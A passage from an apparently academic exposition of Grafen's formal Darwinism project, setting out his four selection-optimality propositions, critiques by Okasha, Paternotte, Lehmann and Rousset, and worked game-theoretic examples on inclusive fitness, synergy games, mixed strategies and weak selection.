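| | Loud reeds | Quiet reeds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Predator near | 0.24 | 0.10 |
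| Predator far | 0.06 | 0.60 |

A deaf animal has to do the same thing whatever the reeds do. The predator is near with probability 0.34, well below the threshold, so a deaf animal should always eat, and its average payoff is 0.979.

An animal that can hear the reeds has better options. When the reeds are loud, the predator is near with probability 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8, so the animal should hide. When they are quiet, the probability falls to 0.10 / 0.70 ≈ 0.14, so it should eat. This strategy has an average payoff of (0.3 × 0.90) + (0.7 × 1.02) = 0.984.

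These divisions apply Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence. An animal that solved the program for these payoffs, and kept solving it when the payoffs changed, would act as if it knew how often predators come near and how to revise that estimate when it heard the reeds. It need not represent any probabilities. An inherited tendency to freeze at loud noises would be enough for the payoffs given here.

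Deaf and hearing animals have the same maximand but different sets of feasible strategies. Grafen lets B be any set, so the program can describe an organism with very limited senses as easily as one with acute hearing.

### What the proof assumes

The proof requires two assumptions, additivity and actor's control, which let Grafen rearrange the Price equation so that selection acts on the effects each individual causes. The proof also uses actor's control to ensure that when one animal changes its strategy, no other animal's inclusive fitness changes.

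Grafen accepts that additivity is "not in general a realistic assumption". One reason he gives for studying the additive case is that biologists often treat small effects as additive, which is useful only if they know what selection does when effects really are additive.

The proof also excludes frequency dependence: the effect of an action on anyone's number of offspring can't depend on how common the action is. The proof therefore doesn't cover the contest over food in the previous section, where fighting is advantageous only against animals that yield. A milder kind of frequency dependence remains because, as Grafen pointed out in 2008, the population averages w̄_s depend on what the population's members do, so the weight that a good or bad year receives in the maximand does too.

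The least familiar assumption is "universal strategic equivalence". The program has one decision-taker but a population has many members, so Grafen has to assume that they all face the same problem. Every individual must have the same feasible strategies, and a given strategy must have the same expected relative inclusive fitness effect whoever uses it. Individuals can still differ in luck, so lightning may kill one animal and spare its neighbour if both were equally likely to be struck.

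Real animals often violate this assumption. In many species, for instance, an individual's sex is settled before the random assignment of situations in the model, and males and females face different problems. Social behaviour makes matters worse, as Grafen shows with a hypothetical wasp. She can have two daughters or help her sister have four daughters instead of two. If the relatedness is 0.75, she gains 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 by helping but loses 2, so she shouldn't help.

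But suppose the daughters will later found nests together, and that a group of four succeeds 60 per cent of the time and a pair only 10 per cent. If we count successful nests, the wasp gives up 0.1 of a nest and gains 0.75 × (0.6 - 0.1) = 0.375, so she should help. A sister's third and fourth daughters add more to the expected number of successful nests than her first two, and the calculation is different for a wasp whose sister already has four daughters. Grafen expects that most biologists would work out this case correctly, but he argues that no single general formula for inclusive fitness would give them the answer.

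The model also assumes that generations don't overlap, transmission is fair, there is no mutation, and the population is finite but large. The relatednesses must make the Hamilton residual, the error from using r in place of a recipient's actual genes, small enough to ignore.

### Scope and potential for selection

Grafen describes equilibrium with two conditions. One is that there is "no scope for selection", which means that the expected change in frequency is zero for every possible gene. This includes hypothetical genes, which can be distributed among the individuals in any way. The condition therefore holds only if all individuals attain the same value of the maximand. If one individual did better than the rest, a hypothetical gene found only in that individual would increase in frequency.

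There is "no potential for selection" in relation to a set of strategies if no mutant that used one of them would have spread. To test this, Grafen takes one individual, replaces its strategy g with another strategy a, and gives it a gene that nobody else has. If all individuals attain the same value to begin with, and each has one copy of every gene, the expected change in the new gene's frequency is

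(1/N) × (1 - 1/N) × [F(a) - F(g)]

where N is the size of the population. This is positive whenever a gives a higher value than g. The calculation ignores the mutant's own effect on the population averages, which is one reason why the population has to be large.

The animals in the reeds show how the conditions differ. Suppose each animal has its own predator, so that the population average is nearly the same in every situation and we can compare payoffs directly. If every animal always eats, each averages 0.979, so there is no scope for selection. But there is potential for selection if hearing is feasible, because a mutant that hid when the reeds were loud would average 0.984 and spread.

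### The four propositions

Grafen proves four links between gene frequencies and the program:

1. If every individual solves the program, there is no scope for selection and no potential for selection.
2. If all individuals attain the same value of the maximand but don't solve the program, there is no scope for selection but there is potential for selection.
3. If individuals attain different values, there is scope for selection, and the expected change in each gene's frequency equals its covariance with the values attained.
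4. If there is no scope for selection and no potential for selection, every individual solves the program.

The proof of the first proposition starts from universal strategic equivalence, which means that all individuals face the same program. If they all solve it, they all attain its maximum, perhaps with different but equally good strategies. No gene can then be associated with a higher value, so no gene's expected frequency changes. A mutant can't spread either, because it has to use a feasible strategy, and no feasible strategy yields more than the maximum.

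The fourth proposition goes in the opposite direction, from gene frequencies to behaviour. If there is no scope for selection, all individuals attain the same value. If one of them were not solving the program, some feasible strategy would give it a higher value. If that individual switched to the better strategy and carried a new gene, everyone else's inclusive fitness would stay the same by actor's control, so the gene would be associated with an above-average value and would spread. That contradicts the assumption that there is no potential for selection, so every individual must be solving the program.

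The third proposition applies to populations that are still evolving. Suppose the animals in the reeds reproduce asexually, and half of them hide from loud reeds and half always eat. The average payoff is 0.9813, and the allele for hiding from loud reeds rises from 50 to 50.14 per cent in one generation. Hammerstein's streetcar argument, by contrast, concerns only the final outcome of evolution.

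Grafen admitted in 2002 that links of this kind may look like "weak truisms" to anyone who already believes that selection optimizes, but he wanted to derive them without assuming that it does.

### What the proof leaves open

Grafen does not prove that any population will reach equilibrium. His model counts each individual's successful eggs and sperm but doesn't specify how they combine into offspring, so it gives the next generation's gene frequencies but not its genotypes. Without the genotypes, one can't run the model for a second generation. Geneticists call such a model dynamically insufficient. In 2008 Grafen wrote that concluding when to expect optimal individuals would require further assumptions about the dynamics, although he thought the results suggested that populations at equilibrium would be at or close to the optimum much of the time.

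A population can even move away from the optimum while all four propositions remain true. In an example from Grafen's 2002 paper, a population consists of AA and BB individuals, which have the best phenotype, while AB individuals would have a worse one. Suppose AA and BB are equally common. There is no scope for selection, and the frequencies of A and B stay at 50 per cent, but after one round of random mating, half the population is AB. Grafen replies that shuffling genes into new combinations contributes nothing to design, so a mathematical version of Darwin's argument can leave it out. That may be a fair account of design, but half the population would still be badly adapted.

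The proof also doesn't specify which strategies are in the set B. If the animals in the reeds have no mutations that would let them hear, a population that always eats solves its program, even though hearing is biologically possible and other species may have it. The fourth proposition therefore implies that organisms use the best strategy in B, however few strategies B contains.

A biologist needs evidence beyond Grafen's proof to predict that real animals will be close to the best phenotype. Birch treats this prediction as an empirical claim whose truth depends on how stable the environment is, how strong random changes in gene frequency are, and which genes affect the trait.

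### The papers before and after 2006

Grafen first proved the four links in 2002, for organisms that don't affect one another's reproduction. He assumed "pairwise exchangeability" instead of universal strategic equivalence, which means that swapping the chance events that befall any two individuals doesn't change the probabilities. The 2002 proof covers both finite and infinite populations. Grafen limited the social version to finite populations so that readers would have to follow sums rather than integrals.

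The 2008 paper contains the simplest version. It again leaves out social behaviour, and it proves only that behaviour is optimal exactly when there is no actual or potential selection. Grafen wrote the paper after preparing a master's course in Kingston, Ontario, and realizing that his earlier work was "unapproachably complicated".

Another paper from 2006 deals with classes of individuals, such as males and females or large and small offspring. It weights each class by its reproductive value, a measure of how much an individual of that class contributes to future generations. This would help with the wasps, whose daughters differ in value, but Grafen thought it would not be enough, because the extra daughters also improve the prospects of the sister's existing ones. In 2008 he still listed combining classes and social behaviour in one model as future work.

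*Defining fitness in an uncertain world* extends the project to any set of classes, to populations whose numbers fluctuate, and to environments in which current conditions affect the probabilities of future ones. It derives a Price equation and a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem for these cases, but does not link them to optimization programs. Its results therefore describe how selection changes gene frequencies under more realistic conditions, but do not prove that individuals maximize anything.

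### The exchange in *Biology and Philosophy*

In 2014 the journal *Biology and Philosophy* published an outline of the project by Grafen, commentaries by biologists and philosophers, and his response. In *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, Okasha and Paternotte (2014) supported the project's aims but doubted that Grafen's links between selection and optimality justify the practice of behavioural ecologists, who assume that selection, left to itself, will produce well-designed animals. That assumption requires that a wide range of phenotypes be feasible and that genetics not prevent the best one from taking over. Grafen's links would still hold in a world where neither condition was met and most animals were badly designed.

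In his outline, Grafen called the cases where fitness is not maximized "exceptional" and said that some of the links then hold only trivially, as any statement "if x, then y" does when x is false. Okasha and Paternotte point out that the presence of trivially true links can't distinguish the exceptional cases from the ordinary ones. In any population, either all individuals solve the program, or they all do equally well without solving it, or they do unequally well. Exactly one of the first three propositions therefore applies, and the other two are trivially true.

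This objection seems right. If most animals are well adapted, biologists have a reason to assume optimality when studying them, but the justification comes from the success of that research rather than from Grafen's theorems. The theorems do clarify what biologists are assuming. Okasha and Paternotte suggest using the links to study when selection will establish the best phenotype, which would help to isolate behavioural ecologists' unstated assumption.

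Okasha and Paternotte also question why Grafen's definition of "scope for selection" includes hypothetical genes. The sickle-cell equilibrium looks like a counterexample to his third proposition, since people differ in fitness but gene frequencies are not changing. Grafen told them that he meant every gene that could logically exist. A hypothetical gene found only in the fittest people would increase, so by his definition there is still scope for selection. Okasha and Paternotte call this reading "slightly peculiar". They note that Grafen's 2014 outline drops the claim that unequal values imply scope for selection and keeps only the covariance.

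Okasha and Paternotte think the links are better used as axioms for the concept of fitness. Biologists and philosophers have long disagreed about how to define fitness, and one approach is to list the conditions that any measure of it must satisfy. The third proposition alone determines the maximand except for an added constant. Suppose two quantities both had the right covariance with every possible gene. Their difference would have zero covariance with every distribution of scores among individuals, including the difference itself. The difference would then have zero variance, so it would be the same for everyone.

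In his response, *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014), Grafen welcomed the idea of "axiomatizing fitness". He admitted that he had oversold the project somewhat, particularly on whether it covered all organic design, and he left open whether an optimization program is the right way to represent design. But he "emphatically rejected" every claim of substantive technical error.

The most serious technical criticism, in Lehmann and Rousset's *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization* (2014), concerns the test for potential selection, in which only one individual has a new gene. Suppose the gene makes its carrier give up one offspring so that a full sibling can have three more. The carrier's inclusive fitness rises by (0.5 × 3) - 1 = 0.5, so according to Grafen's formula the gene should spread. But the sibling doesn't have the gene, and its three extra offspring won't either.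 The only effect on the gene is that its carrier has one fewer offspring. Lehmann and Rousset argue that the test therefore measures only an individual's effect on itself. In Hamilton's reasoning, when a gene copy in one animal changes, a relative's copy should also change with probability r.

Lehmann and Rousset appear to be right about the test as Grafen wrote it. He assumes that r accurately represents the recipients' genes, and this can't be true of a gene that no recipient carries. If effects are additive, however, the proof can be repaired by imagining a rare gene that relatives have inherited in the usual way but that only one carrier expresses. The sibling then has the gene with probability one-half, so half of its three extra offspring count on average, and the gene gains 0.5 as the formula requires. The 2002 proof doesn't need this repair, because in that model no individual affects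 another's reproduction.

Lehmann and Rousset also object to the model's dynamic insufficiency. If a biologist calculates relatedness from the genotypes in a particular population, both relatedness and the maximand depend on that population's gene frequencies. The theory doesn't specify which populations are likely to arise, so Lehmann and Rousset can't see how it could predict the behaviour we should expect to observe. They add that when Grafen reinterpreted a model of altruism on a cyclical network in 2007, he used a fuller method that tracks how likely neighbours are to share genes, rather than his own program.

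Grafen had defended this feature of the model in 2008. He argued that nobody studying animals in the field could hope to know the genotypes of every parent and offspring, and that a result that doesn't depend on such details holds for many genetic systems at once. Because the links are exactly true as far as they go, he thought it most unlikely that a complete model would yield a different maximand. The defence works best for close relatives under weak selection, because their relatedness can be taken from a family tree and is the same for all genes with the same pattern of inheritance, whatever their frequencies. The defence is less convincing for neighbours in a population where animals rarely move far, since their relatedness depends on the population's history.

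A further objection concerns the quantity organisms maximize, which Grafen calls the inclusive fitness effect. Lehmann and Rousset point out that Hamilton's inclusive fitness effect is zero at an intermediate stable level of behaviour. Suppose an animal gives an amount of help z, which lowers its own fitness by z² and raises its full sibling's by 2z. The total effect on its inclusive fitness is (0.5 × 2z) - z² = z - z², which is highest, at 0.25, when z = 0.5. Hamilton's effect is the change caused by giving slightly more help. It is proportional to 1 - 2z, so it is zero at z = 0.5, where the total effect peaks.

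Grafen confirmed to Lehmann and Rousset that his maximand is built from effects that can be separated into a cost that depends only on the actor's behaviour and a benefit that depends only on the partner's. The disagreement then mostly disappears, because Hamilton's effect is the slope of Grafen's maximand. But Grafen's condition is stricter than Hamilton's. Under weak selection, Hamilton's effect still gives the direction of evolution when the costs and benefits can't be separated. Lehmann and Rousset show that one can construct a quantity with that slope even then, but it no longer corresponds to anyone's number of offspring or to any clear biological goal.

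They also note that Grafen's maximand depends on only one individual's strategy, so it cannot represent best responses. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* accepts that the fitness function must also include the strategy already established in the population.

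## When the effects of social behaviour do not add up

Grafen's proof assumes that the effects of social behaviour add up, but the value of help often depends on what the recipient does, as in the earlier example of alarm calls. Okasha and Martens asked whether organisms still act as if they were maximizing inclusive fitness in such cases.

One way to test what organisms evolve to maximize is to compare two versions of the same game. In one, organisms inherit their strategies and selection changes how common each strategy is. In the other, rational players choose strategies to maximize a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. If the players' Nash equilibrium, where each strategy is a best response to the other, matches the outcome of selection, then organisms evolve to act as if maximizing that utility function.

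### The additive game

Asexual organisms meet in pairs, and each is either altruistic or selfish. Let r = 0.5, b = 4 and c = 1. Because rb is greater than c, altruists take over the population. Two players who valued only their own payoffs would both be selfish, as in the earlier altruism game.

Okasha and Martens therefore consider players who also value their partner's payoff:

U(i, j) = V(i, j) + r V(j, i)

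Here V(i, j) is the payoff for playing i against a partner who plays j. Against an altruist, altruism is worth 3 + (0.5 × 3) = 4.5 and selfishness is worth 4 - 0.5 = 3.5. Against a selfish partner, altruism is worth -1 + (0.5 × 4) = 1 and selfishness is worth zero. Altruism is better by rb - c = 1 in both cases, so both players choose it. The players' choice matches the outcome of selection for any b and c, as long as r stays constant.

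### One-third or four-ninths

Now suppose that two altruists who meet each receive an additional payoff d, which may be negative. Okasha and Martens call this a synergy game. If d = -1.5, the payoffs are:

| | Altruistic partner | Selfish partner |
|---|---:|---:|
| Altruist | 1.5 | -1 |
| Selfish organism | 4 | 0 |

Let p be the proportion of altruists. With r = 0.5, an altruist's partner is altruistic with probability 0.5 + 0.5p, and a selfish organism's partner is altruistic with probability 0.5p. The average payoffs are

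altruist: 1.5(0.5 + 0.5p) - (0.5 - 0.5p) = 0.25 + 1.25p

selfish: 4 × 0.5p = 2p

These are equal when p = 1/3. Altruists do better when they are rarer than this and worse when they are more common, so the population settles at one-third altruists.

For players who value their own payoff plus half of their partner's, altruism is worth 2.25 against an altruist and 1 against a selfish partner. Selfishness is worth 3.5 and zero. If the partner is altruistic with probability π, the expected utilities are

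altruism: 2.25π + (1 - π) = 1 + 1.25π

selfishness: 3.5π

These are equal when π = 4/9, so at equilibrium the players choose altruism with probability 4/9. In a population where one-third are altruists, a selfish organism could gain 0.25 in expected utility by becoming altruistic, but selection does not favour the change.

The difference arises because relatedness has two effects in the evolving population. It makes an altruist's help more likely to reach other altruists, and it makes altruists more likely to meet each other and incur the loss d. The players account for relatedness when they value their partner's payoff, but they treat their partner's strategy as independent of their own. This assumption doesn't matter in the additive game, because a partner's altruism is worth the same to an altruist as to a selfish organism.

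### A goal that changes with gene frequencies

The regression version of Hamilton's rule, in which B and C are coefficients fitted to the population, still gives the right direction of change in the synergy game. It might seem that we could put B and C into the utility function in place of b and c. But the coefficients depend on how common altruists are:

| Proportion of altruists | B | C | rB - C |
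|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Almost none | 3.50 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| One-third | 3.33 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Almost all | 3.00 | 2.00 | -0.50 |

Okasha and Martens object that a link between selection and an organism's goal would be trivial if the goal could change whenever gene frequencies did. If we recalculate what an organism values in each generation to match what selection favours, we only redescribe selection and do not identify anything that organisms consistently pursue. The utility function may therefore contain only the fixed payoffs and r.

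*Inclusive Fitness and Game Theory* shows that any symmetric game can be rewritten as an additive one without changing how selection acts, but only if the new payoffs depend on the frequencies of the strategies. Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, defends such payoffs by pointing out that economists' utility functions often contain weights that the agent does not care about in themselves, such as the strength of its aversion to inequality. Paternotte adds that relatedness, r, is also a population statistic, so anyone who rejects utility functions containing population statistics would have to reject inclusive fitness too.

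This is a good reply to the objection that an organism can't care about a statistic, but not to the objection that its goal would keep changing. In the synergy game, r stays at 0.5, but B and C change as altruists spread, because they depend on the chance that an altruist meets another altruist, which rises from 0.5 to 1. Okasha and Martens accept that inclusive fitness would face the same objection if r also changed as the population evolved.

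### Grafen's 1979 payoff

A different utility function does match selection in the synergy game. Grafen proposed it in 1979:

U(i, j) = r V(i, i) + (1 - r) V(i, j)

A player's utility is a weighted average of the payoff it would receive if its partner chose the same strategy and the payoff it receives given its partner's actual strategy. In the synergy game, the utility of altruism is 1.5 against an altruist and (0.5 × 1.5) - (0.5 × 1) = 0.25 against a selfish partner. The utility of selfishness is 2 against an altruist and 0 against a selfish partner. If the partner is altruistic with probability π, the expected utilities are 0.25 + 1.25π for altruism and 2π for selfishness. These are equal when π = 1/3, so the players choose altruism with that probability. The expected utilities match the average payoffs in the evolving population, with π in place of p, the frequency of altruists.

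In *Evolution of Behavior in Family Games*, Bergstrom (2000) calls this a "semi-Kantian" payoff, after Kant's principle that one should act as one could want everyone to act. A player with this utility function acts as if it believed its relative would copy its behaviour with probability r. An inclusive fitness maximizer instead acts as if it valued its relative's fitness r times as much as its own.

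Grafen was responding to Maynard Smith's suggestion that inclusive fitness could be used to analyse games between relatives. His example was the hawk-dove game, a contest between fighters and yielders. In the contest over food described earlier, siblings who valued their own payoff plus half of their partner's would fight with probability 1/6. But if each sibling inherits a tendency either always to fight or always to yield, selection eliminates fighting, because at least half of a fighter's partners are also fighters.

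Grafen's model fits organisms that reproduce asexually, but Bergstrom derives the same payoff for siblings in sexually reproducing species. When a dominant allele is rare, a carrier's full sibling has a one-half chance of also carrying it and so behaving the same way. The carrier's expected survival is therefore ½V(i, i) + ½V(i, j), where i is the mutant behaviour and j the normal one.

Paternotte proves that Grafen's payoff matches selection in every symmetric game with two players and two actions, but argues that it fails in a game with three actions. In that game, animals with two copies of a cooperative allele cooperate fully, those with one copy cooperate less, and those with none do not cooperate. Paternotte finds that r affects how common the allele must be before full cooperators do best, whereas full cooperation is always an equilibrium under Grafen's payoff. However, by Paternotte's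 formulas, full cooperators always do best once the allele's frequency exceeds one-half. A population of full cooperators is therefore stable for any r, as Grafen's payoff predicts, so the example doesn't seem to show a failure.

Grafen's payoff is neighbour-modulated fitness expressed as a goal. Unlike inclusive fitness, it credits an organism, through the term r V(i, i), for a similarity to its partner that the organism doesn't cause.

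### Several quantities, one behaviour

In the additive game, selection matches the behaviour of players with any of several utility functions. With b = 4, c = 1 and r = 0.5, three of them give these values:

| Utility function | Altruism, altruistic partner | Selfishness, altruistic partner | Altruism, selfish partner | Selfishness, selfish partner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Own payoff plus r times partner's | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 0 |
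| Hamilton's 1964 definition | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grafen's 1979 payoff | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Altruism is better by one in every row, whatever the partner does. In general, we can add any amount to a player's utility without changing its best response, provided the amount depends only on the partner's strategy. Game theorists call this a "local shift". Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number also leaves the best response unchanged.

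If animals in an additive game behave as if they maximize inclusive fitness, their behaviour is equally good evidence that they maximize Grafen's payoff, so biologists can't tell from the animals' choices which quantity is the maximand. In a non-additive game, maximizing the two quantities leads to different behaviour, and Okasha and Martens conclude that Grafen's payoff identifies the goal in a wider range of cases.

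### Goals in a population of patches

In the two-player games r is given, but in the model of Lehmann and colleagues it depends on how many young leave the patch where they were born. The population has infinitely many patches, each with the same number of adults. A mutant founds a local lineage, which eventually dies out on its patch but may send migrants elsewhere. Lehmann and colleagues prove that a strategy is uninvadable if and only if no mutant's lineage averages more than one surviving descendant per member in each time period. This average describes a gene's success over many generations, so they ask whether an individual could pursue some goal that would lead to the same strategies.

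One possible goal for an individual is to maximize its own fitness plus r times the fitness of each neighbour on its patch, where r is relatedness. Another extends Grafen's payoff to larger groups by averaging the individual's fitness over the possible numbers of neighbours that copy its behaviour. For traits that vary along a single scale, a tiny change from an uninvadable strategy produces no gain under either goal, to a first approximation. A maximum must meet this condition, but a minimum can meet it too. When the effects of different individuals' behaviour depend on one another, an uninvadable strategy may not maximize the relatedness-weighted sum. In an example with two adults per patch, it fails to do so only when few young migrate.

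The extended version of Grafen's payoff matches selection more closely, but it can fail when a mutant's behaviour changes its relatedness to its neighbours. For example, a mutant that helps more of its relatives survive on the patch may then live among more copies of the mutant allele than the payoff accounts for. When siblings interact once and then all disperse, their relatedness does not depend on their behaviour, and Grafen's payoff matches selection in every such game.

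Lehmann and colleagues conclude that no simple individual goal works in general. But if behaviour only slightly affects how many young an individual produces or how likely it is to survive, they find a goal that works for any game. It combines what they call selfishness (the individual's own payoff), Kantian morality (the payoff it would get if its neighbours did the same) and rivalry (its advantage over its neighbours). Rivalry matters because neighbours' young compete for the same breeding places.

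Suppose each patch has two adults, one dies in each period, and half the young migrate. If behaviour affects the number of young, the formula gives weights of 0.57 to the individual's own payoff, 0.29 to the payoff if both did the same, and 0.10 to the individual's advantage. In this model, the first two weights approach zero as migration falls to zero. If all the young migrate, only the individual's own payoff counts.

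### Levin and Grafen's reply

In *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* (2021), Levin and Grafen object that neither of these studies tested Hamilton's inclusive fitness. Okasha and Martens's measure adds r times the partner's whole payoff, including the part that the actor didn't cause. Levin and Grafen propose instead

U(i, j) = V(i, j) + r[V(j, i) - V(j, j)]

where j is the strategy already established in the population. The actor gets credit only for the difference it makes to its partner by playing i instead of j.

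This is closer to Hamilton's definition, but it doesn't change the answer. The subtracted term, r V(j, j), is the same whatever the actor does, so this is another local shift. In the synergy game, altruism against an established population of altruists is now worth 1.5 instead of 2.25, and selfishness is worth 2.75 instead of 3.5. Selfishness is still better by 1.25, and the players still choose altruism with probability 4/9.

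The important step in Levin and Grafen's reply is to change the evolutionary model. In Okasha and Martens's model, each organism is either always altruistic or always selfish. Levin and Grafen assume "probabilistic mixing", meaning that for any two strategies, organisms can also inherit a tendency to play one with a certain probability and the other the rest of the time.

Suppose that every organism helps with probability π, and a rare mutant helps with probability π + ε. With r = 0.5, half of the mutant's partners are also mutants, so its partners help with an average probability of π + 0.5ε. In the synergy game, the mutant's advantage over a normal organism is

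ε(1 - 2.25π) - 0.75ε²

When π = 4/9, the first term is zero and the second is negative for every mutant, whether it helps more or less than normal. The population is therefore uninvadable at 4/9, which is also where the inclusive fitness maximizers settle.

The ε² term appears because two related mutants sometimes both help when normal organisms would not have. If each is 1 per cent more likely to help, this happens in about one encounter in 10,000. Mixing therefore produces a form of weak selection, in which terms like ε² are small enough to ignore and the effects of mutations are nearly additive, even though the game's payoffs are not.

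According to Bergstrom, Grafen noticed in 1979 that inclusive fitness "amazingly happens to give the correct answer" for mixed strategies in the hawk-dove game. Levin and Grafen extend the result to the patch model, where they find that the conditions for an uninvadable strategy match those for maximizing inclusive fitness.

### What the mixing assumption costs

The reply depends on which mutations can arise. In a population of one-third pure altruists and two-thirds selfish organisms, the average payoff in the synergy game is 0.67. A rare mutant that helped half the time would average 0.85, because two mutants that met would both help only a quarter of the time. The population is therefore stable only as long as such mutants don't appear. Once every organism helps with probability 4/9, neither pure type can invade.

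Levin and Grafen regard mixing as a reasonable central case when biologists don't know the genetics of a behaviour. They guess that if the right mixture can't be inherited, the population will often evolve to the closest possible alternative. The synergy game doesn't support this guess, because selection leads to a population with one-third pure altruists and the rest selfish, whereas 4/9 altruists would be needed to match the average behaviour of the mixed population. Levin and Grafen acknowledge that part of their argument for assuming mixing is intuition that still needs proof.

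Even with mixed strategies, inclusive fitness maximizers can be at an equilibrium that selection would not maintain. Suppose that r = 0.5 and b, c and d are all one, so that altruists do better together. If everyone helps with probability 1/3, no inclusive fitness maximizer can gain by changing its strategy. But mutants that help slightly more or slightly less spread, and selection drives the population towards complete altruism or complete selfishness. This fits Bergstrom's account of an earlier result by Hines and Maynard Smith, that with mixed strategies an intermediate equilibrium under Grafen's payoff is also one for inclusive fitness, but the converse may be false.

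Mixing also differs from varying the amount of help: an animal that shares all its food every other day is mixing, while one that shares half every day is varying the amount. *Unifying genetic and game theoretic models of kin selection for continuous traits (1998)* reports that the simple correspondence found for mixtures of discrete strategies doesn't extend to continuous traits in general.

Levin and Grafen's best argument is that most behaviour is conditional. An allele might change an animal's behaviour only when it is hungry and its sibling is not, so two siblings that carry the allele would rarely show the change at the same time. It then makes sense to calculate inclusive fitness as if the recipient behaved normally, even if it carries the allele.

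In Bergstrom's model of older and younger siblings, the quantity that gives the correct equilibrium conditions depends on whether the same gene controls behaviour in both roles. If separate, unlinked genes control the two roles, a mutation that changes how older siblings behave leaves younger siblings' behaviour unchanged, and inclusive fitness gives the correct conditions even when payoffs are not additive. If one gene controls both roles, a mutation can change both siblings' behaviour in the same encounter, and the correct quantity is a version of Grafen's 1979 payoff.

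## Weak selection as the condition for individual maximization

Allowing mixed strategies restores inclusive fitness maximization in many non-additive games because it makes selection weak near an equilibrium. Theorists broadly agree that organisms at equilibrium act as if they were maximizing inclusive fitness when selection is weak, but they use "weak selection" to mean two different assumptions.

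### Small mutations and small stakes

Under δ-weak selection, a mutant behaves almost like a normal animal. It might give an alarm call on 51 per cent of occasions instead of 50, which is a small change even if a call can get the caller killed. Under w-weak selection, a mutant may behave very differently, but the behaviour has little effect on fitness, as when it always shares a crumb and others never do.

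Birch uses alarm calls to show how small mutations restore additivity. In the earlier example, a call leaves the caller with one fewer offspring and gives its partner three more if the partner is silent, but only two more if the partner also calls. Now suppose that animals normally call with probability q = 0.2, but a rare mutant calls with probability q + δ. With r = 0.5, half of the mutant's partners are also mutants.

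An extra call costs the mutant one offspring, plus 0.2 because it now benefits less from its partner's usual calls, so c = 1.2. The average benefit to a normal partner is b = (0.8 × 3) + (0.2 × 2) = 2.8. The mutant's advantage over a normal animal is

δ(rb - c) - rδ² = 0.2δ - 0.5δ²

As with mixed strategies, the squared term comes from occasions when two mutants both make an extra call. If δ = 0.01, this term is 0.00005, compared with 0.002 for the δ term, so we can ignore it and Hamilton's rule gives the right answer. But a mutant that always called would have δ = 0.8, and its advantage would be 0.16 - 0.32 = -0.16. Selection would remove it, even though rb is greater than c.

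Small stakes don't have the same effect. If we divide every payoff in the synergy game by 1,000, b, c and d shrink by the same factor, so the population still settles at one-third altruists and inclusive fitness maximizers still choose altruism with probability 4/9. *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (2019), which models individuals on a network, accordingly lists additivity and weak selection as separate requirements.

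Small stakes do help when the effects of different behaviours multiply, because they keep the combined effect close to the sum. If two helpers each raise an animal's chance of survival by 1 per cent, the combined increase is 2.01 per cent. Small stakes also prevent selection from greatly changing who lives near whom, so relatedness stays nearly constant.

Results derived under weak selection may not hold when selection is stronger. In an infinitely large population, the strength of selection affects only how fast strategies spread. But *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* (Wu, García and colleagues, 2013) found that in a finite population, the most common strategy at one strength of selection can be the least common at another. In randomly generated two-player games, the ranking of strategies often changes with the strength of selection when there are three or more strategies,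 and almost always does when there are at least eight.

### Whose fitness is at a maximum?

Lehmann and Rousset (2020), in *When Do Individuals Maximize Their Inclusive Fitness?*, compare three perspectives on the same evolutionary process. They model infinitely many groups of fixed size, whose members belong to classes such as queens, workers and males. They ask what is at a maximum when the population is uninvadable, meaning every possible mutant dies out.

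The recipient-centred perspective averages the reproduction of the individuals that carry a mutant allele. In one example, each colony of a termite-like insect has a queen, her mate and one worker that helps them breed. The worker has no offspring, so it scores zero, even though selection acts on its behaviour. The queen's mate has offspring, but his behaviour has no effect on anyone's reproduction.

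In the actor-centred perspective, the effects of a worker's help count towards the worker's own inclusive fitness. Suppose that a normal worker raises the colony's output by 50 per cent and a mutant worker raises it by 65 per cent. Output is then 1.65 / 1.5 = 1.1 times normal. By Lehmann and Rousset's formula, the mutant worker's inclusive fitness is one-tenth of the combined reproductive value of a gene copy in a breeding female and one in a breeding male.

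Lehmann and Rousset prove that in an uninvadable state, the normal behaviour of each class gives it the highest inclusive fitness available to it, however strong selection is. But this is the inclusive fitness of the average carrier of an allele in that class. It depends on how often carriers are in each kind of group and on how many of their neighbours share the allele. The survival, reproduction and movements of their ancestors determined both, so no living individual controls them.

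The earlier dispersal model shows the difficulty. With three parents per group and one-fifth of migrants dying, relatedness is about 0.42 if half the young leave home and about 0.76 if only a tenth do. An allele that kept most of its carriers at home would surround them with other carriers after several generations. A single young animal that stays at home can't surround itself with relatives this way, because dispersal in earlier generations has already determined who its neighbours are.

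Behavioural ecologists usually have the rational-actor perspective in mind, which treats each animal as if it chose its behaviour independently, given what everyone else does. Under strong selection, Lehmann and Rousset can construct a quantity that such an animal would maximize only by pretending that the animal's choice also determines its genetic and social surroundings.

Under weak selection, we no longer need this pretence. Even if all the young in the dispersal example left with probability 0.49 instead of 0.5, relatedness would rise only from 0.420 to 0.424. The effect of this rise on a mutant's success is the product of two small differences, so we can treat relatedness as fixed. Lehmann and Rousset then prove that each individual appears to maximize its own inclusive fitness when everyone else does the same. A biologist can assign this inclusive fitness to an animal without knowing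 its genotype.

The proof covers both kinds of weak selection, but its costs and benefits are regression averages. When the stakes are small and mutations are large, these averages depend on how often relatives behave alike, as well as on how one animal's action affects another. The theorem therefore doesn't justify the simpler calculation that failed in the synergy game.

The model also assumes that the environment is constant and that individuals do not recognize kin by genetic cues. Lehmann and Rousset expect the result to hold under most extensions, provided that modellers keep track of more kinds of surroundings. They also judge Grafen's 2006 proof more favourably than they did in 2014. They now write that his conclusion about individual maximization holds if one follows a mutant's effects over several generations, and that their own analysis implies it.

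### Synergy with limited mixing

Wild and West use a weak-selection approximation for a synergy game in a population whose members mix only partly. A parameter m measures mixing, from near zero for almost none to one for complete mixing. With b, c and d defined as before, cooperation is more common than non-cooperation in the long run if Hamilton's rule holds with these values:

cost = c - s/2

benefit = b + s/2

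where s = d - (1 - m)(b - c + d)

The quantity s is the synergy that remains after local competition, and the actor and recipient get half each. Two cooperators each gain b - c + d, but the less the population mixes, the more of that gain comes at the expense of relatives. Suppose that b = 3, c = 1 and d = 3:

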